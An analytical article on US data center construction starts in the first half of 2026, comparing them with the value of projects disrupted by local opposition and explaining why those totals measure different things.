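Developers started work on 116 US data center projects worth $81.5 billion between January and June 2026, according to the *August 2026 Data Center Report* from the construction data firm ConstructConnect (Guckes and Bell, 2026). That is more than the $72.5 billion for all of 2025 and more than three times the 2024 total.

At the first half's pace, construction starts would reach about $163 billion in 2026, 2.2 times the 2025 total. Higher construction costs account for much of that rise. The median cost per square foot went from $415 in 2025 to $570 in the first half of 2026, and the average went from $514 to $859. After adjusting for those costs, the floor area of new starts would still grow by somewhere between a third and two-thirds.

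Starts are uneven too. January and June together account for almost 60% of the half-year's value, so one strong month is weak evidence of a trend. But *Data Center Capex Grows in U.S., But Some Cracks Start to Appear* (Egan, 2026) cites separate government data showing that data center investment rose in the second quarter, when Data Center Watch's count fell.

ConstructConnect was tracking another 85 projects, worth $78.2 billion, in late-stage planning with start dates before the end of 2026. Guckes and Bell warn that some of them won't break ground. Their total leaves out Project Kestrel, a planned $100 billion development that would more than double it. Data Center Watch has not described any similar rule for excluding very large projects.

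Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts 84 new proposals worldwide for sites above 100 MW in the first half of the year, and describes the number as still at historic levels despite growing opposition. Data Center Watch counts 120 disrupted projects, all in the United States. If Uptime's list is close to complete, at least 36 of those 120 must be smaller sites or older proposals.

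### Why $198 billion divided by $81.5 billion means nothing

The half-year's disrupted value is 243% of the value of construction starts, so this ratio can't be read as a share. Adding the two values and attributing 71% of the total to opposition would be just as wrong, although that figure looks more reasonable.

Data Center Watch's total appears to include every planned phase of a development, while ConstructConnect counts only construction that has begun. Suppose a developer announces a $10 billion campus in ten equal phases. If the county rejects it, Data Center Watch would add $10 billion to its total. If the county approves it and the first phase breaks ground, ConstructConnect might add only $1 billion, a tenth as much for the same campus.

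The figures also seem to cover different costs. Two announced values in Data Center Watch's first report came to roughly $2,000 or more per square foot, compared with ConstructConnect's median of $570. The figures would therefore probably differ even for a campus built all at once.

A better comparison is with other announced plans. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* puts the US pipeline at 3,146 projects, worth about $3 trillion, due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The $198 billion is about 7% of that value, and the 120 projects are about 4% of that number.

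Even these percentages are only a rough guide to scale. Some disrupted projects may not be in the pipeline, and many projects in the pipeline will never be built, even if no one objects. In Texas, large electricity users had asked to connect more than 410 GW by April 2026, nearly five times the state's record peak demand, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Including speculative projects in the pipeline makes the disrupted share look smaller than it is among serious projects, though the disrupted projects include speculative ones too.

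### Local opposition during a construction boom

Most of the projects that opponents stop are at an early stage. Smolaks found that none of the US projects canceled or at risk in the first six weeks of 2026 had involved any investment in physical infrastructure. Knuhtsen and colleagues similarly argue that opponents often defeat speculative rezonings but rarely slow a funded project that is already underway. This is a strong reason to doubt that local opposition has much effect on how much capacity opens in 2026.

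Opposition can still hurt a funded project. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle. The state's environment department received about 7,155 comments on the site's gas-fired power plants, ordered a public hearing and pushed back its review. Oracle dropped the turbines in favor of fuel cells, but these needed a new gas pipeline, which ran into a separate federal review. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029, while Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027. Opposition was one of several causes, and its share of the delay would be hard to estimate.

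Delays like this matter because there is little spare capacity. The property firm CBRE found that only 1.4% of data center space in the main US markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, despite record construction. It also found that local approvals had joined power and fiber connections as a constraint (Vincent, 2026).

Developers can often build somewhere else in the same state. At least four Indiana counties have adopted moratoria, yet Indiana was one of four states with more than $10 billion of construction starts in the first half of 2026. Opposition therefore limits construction less nationally than at any one site, as long as enough other places still accept projects.

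Construction can be at a record high in 2026 even if this year's opposition reduces it later, because it can take more than four years to get from buying land to opening a data center. Many of the projects that broke ground this year won their approvals before disputes became so common. Any drop caused by the projects blocked in 2026 will mostly appear in construction starts from 2027 onward.
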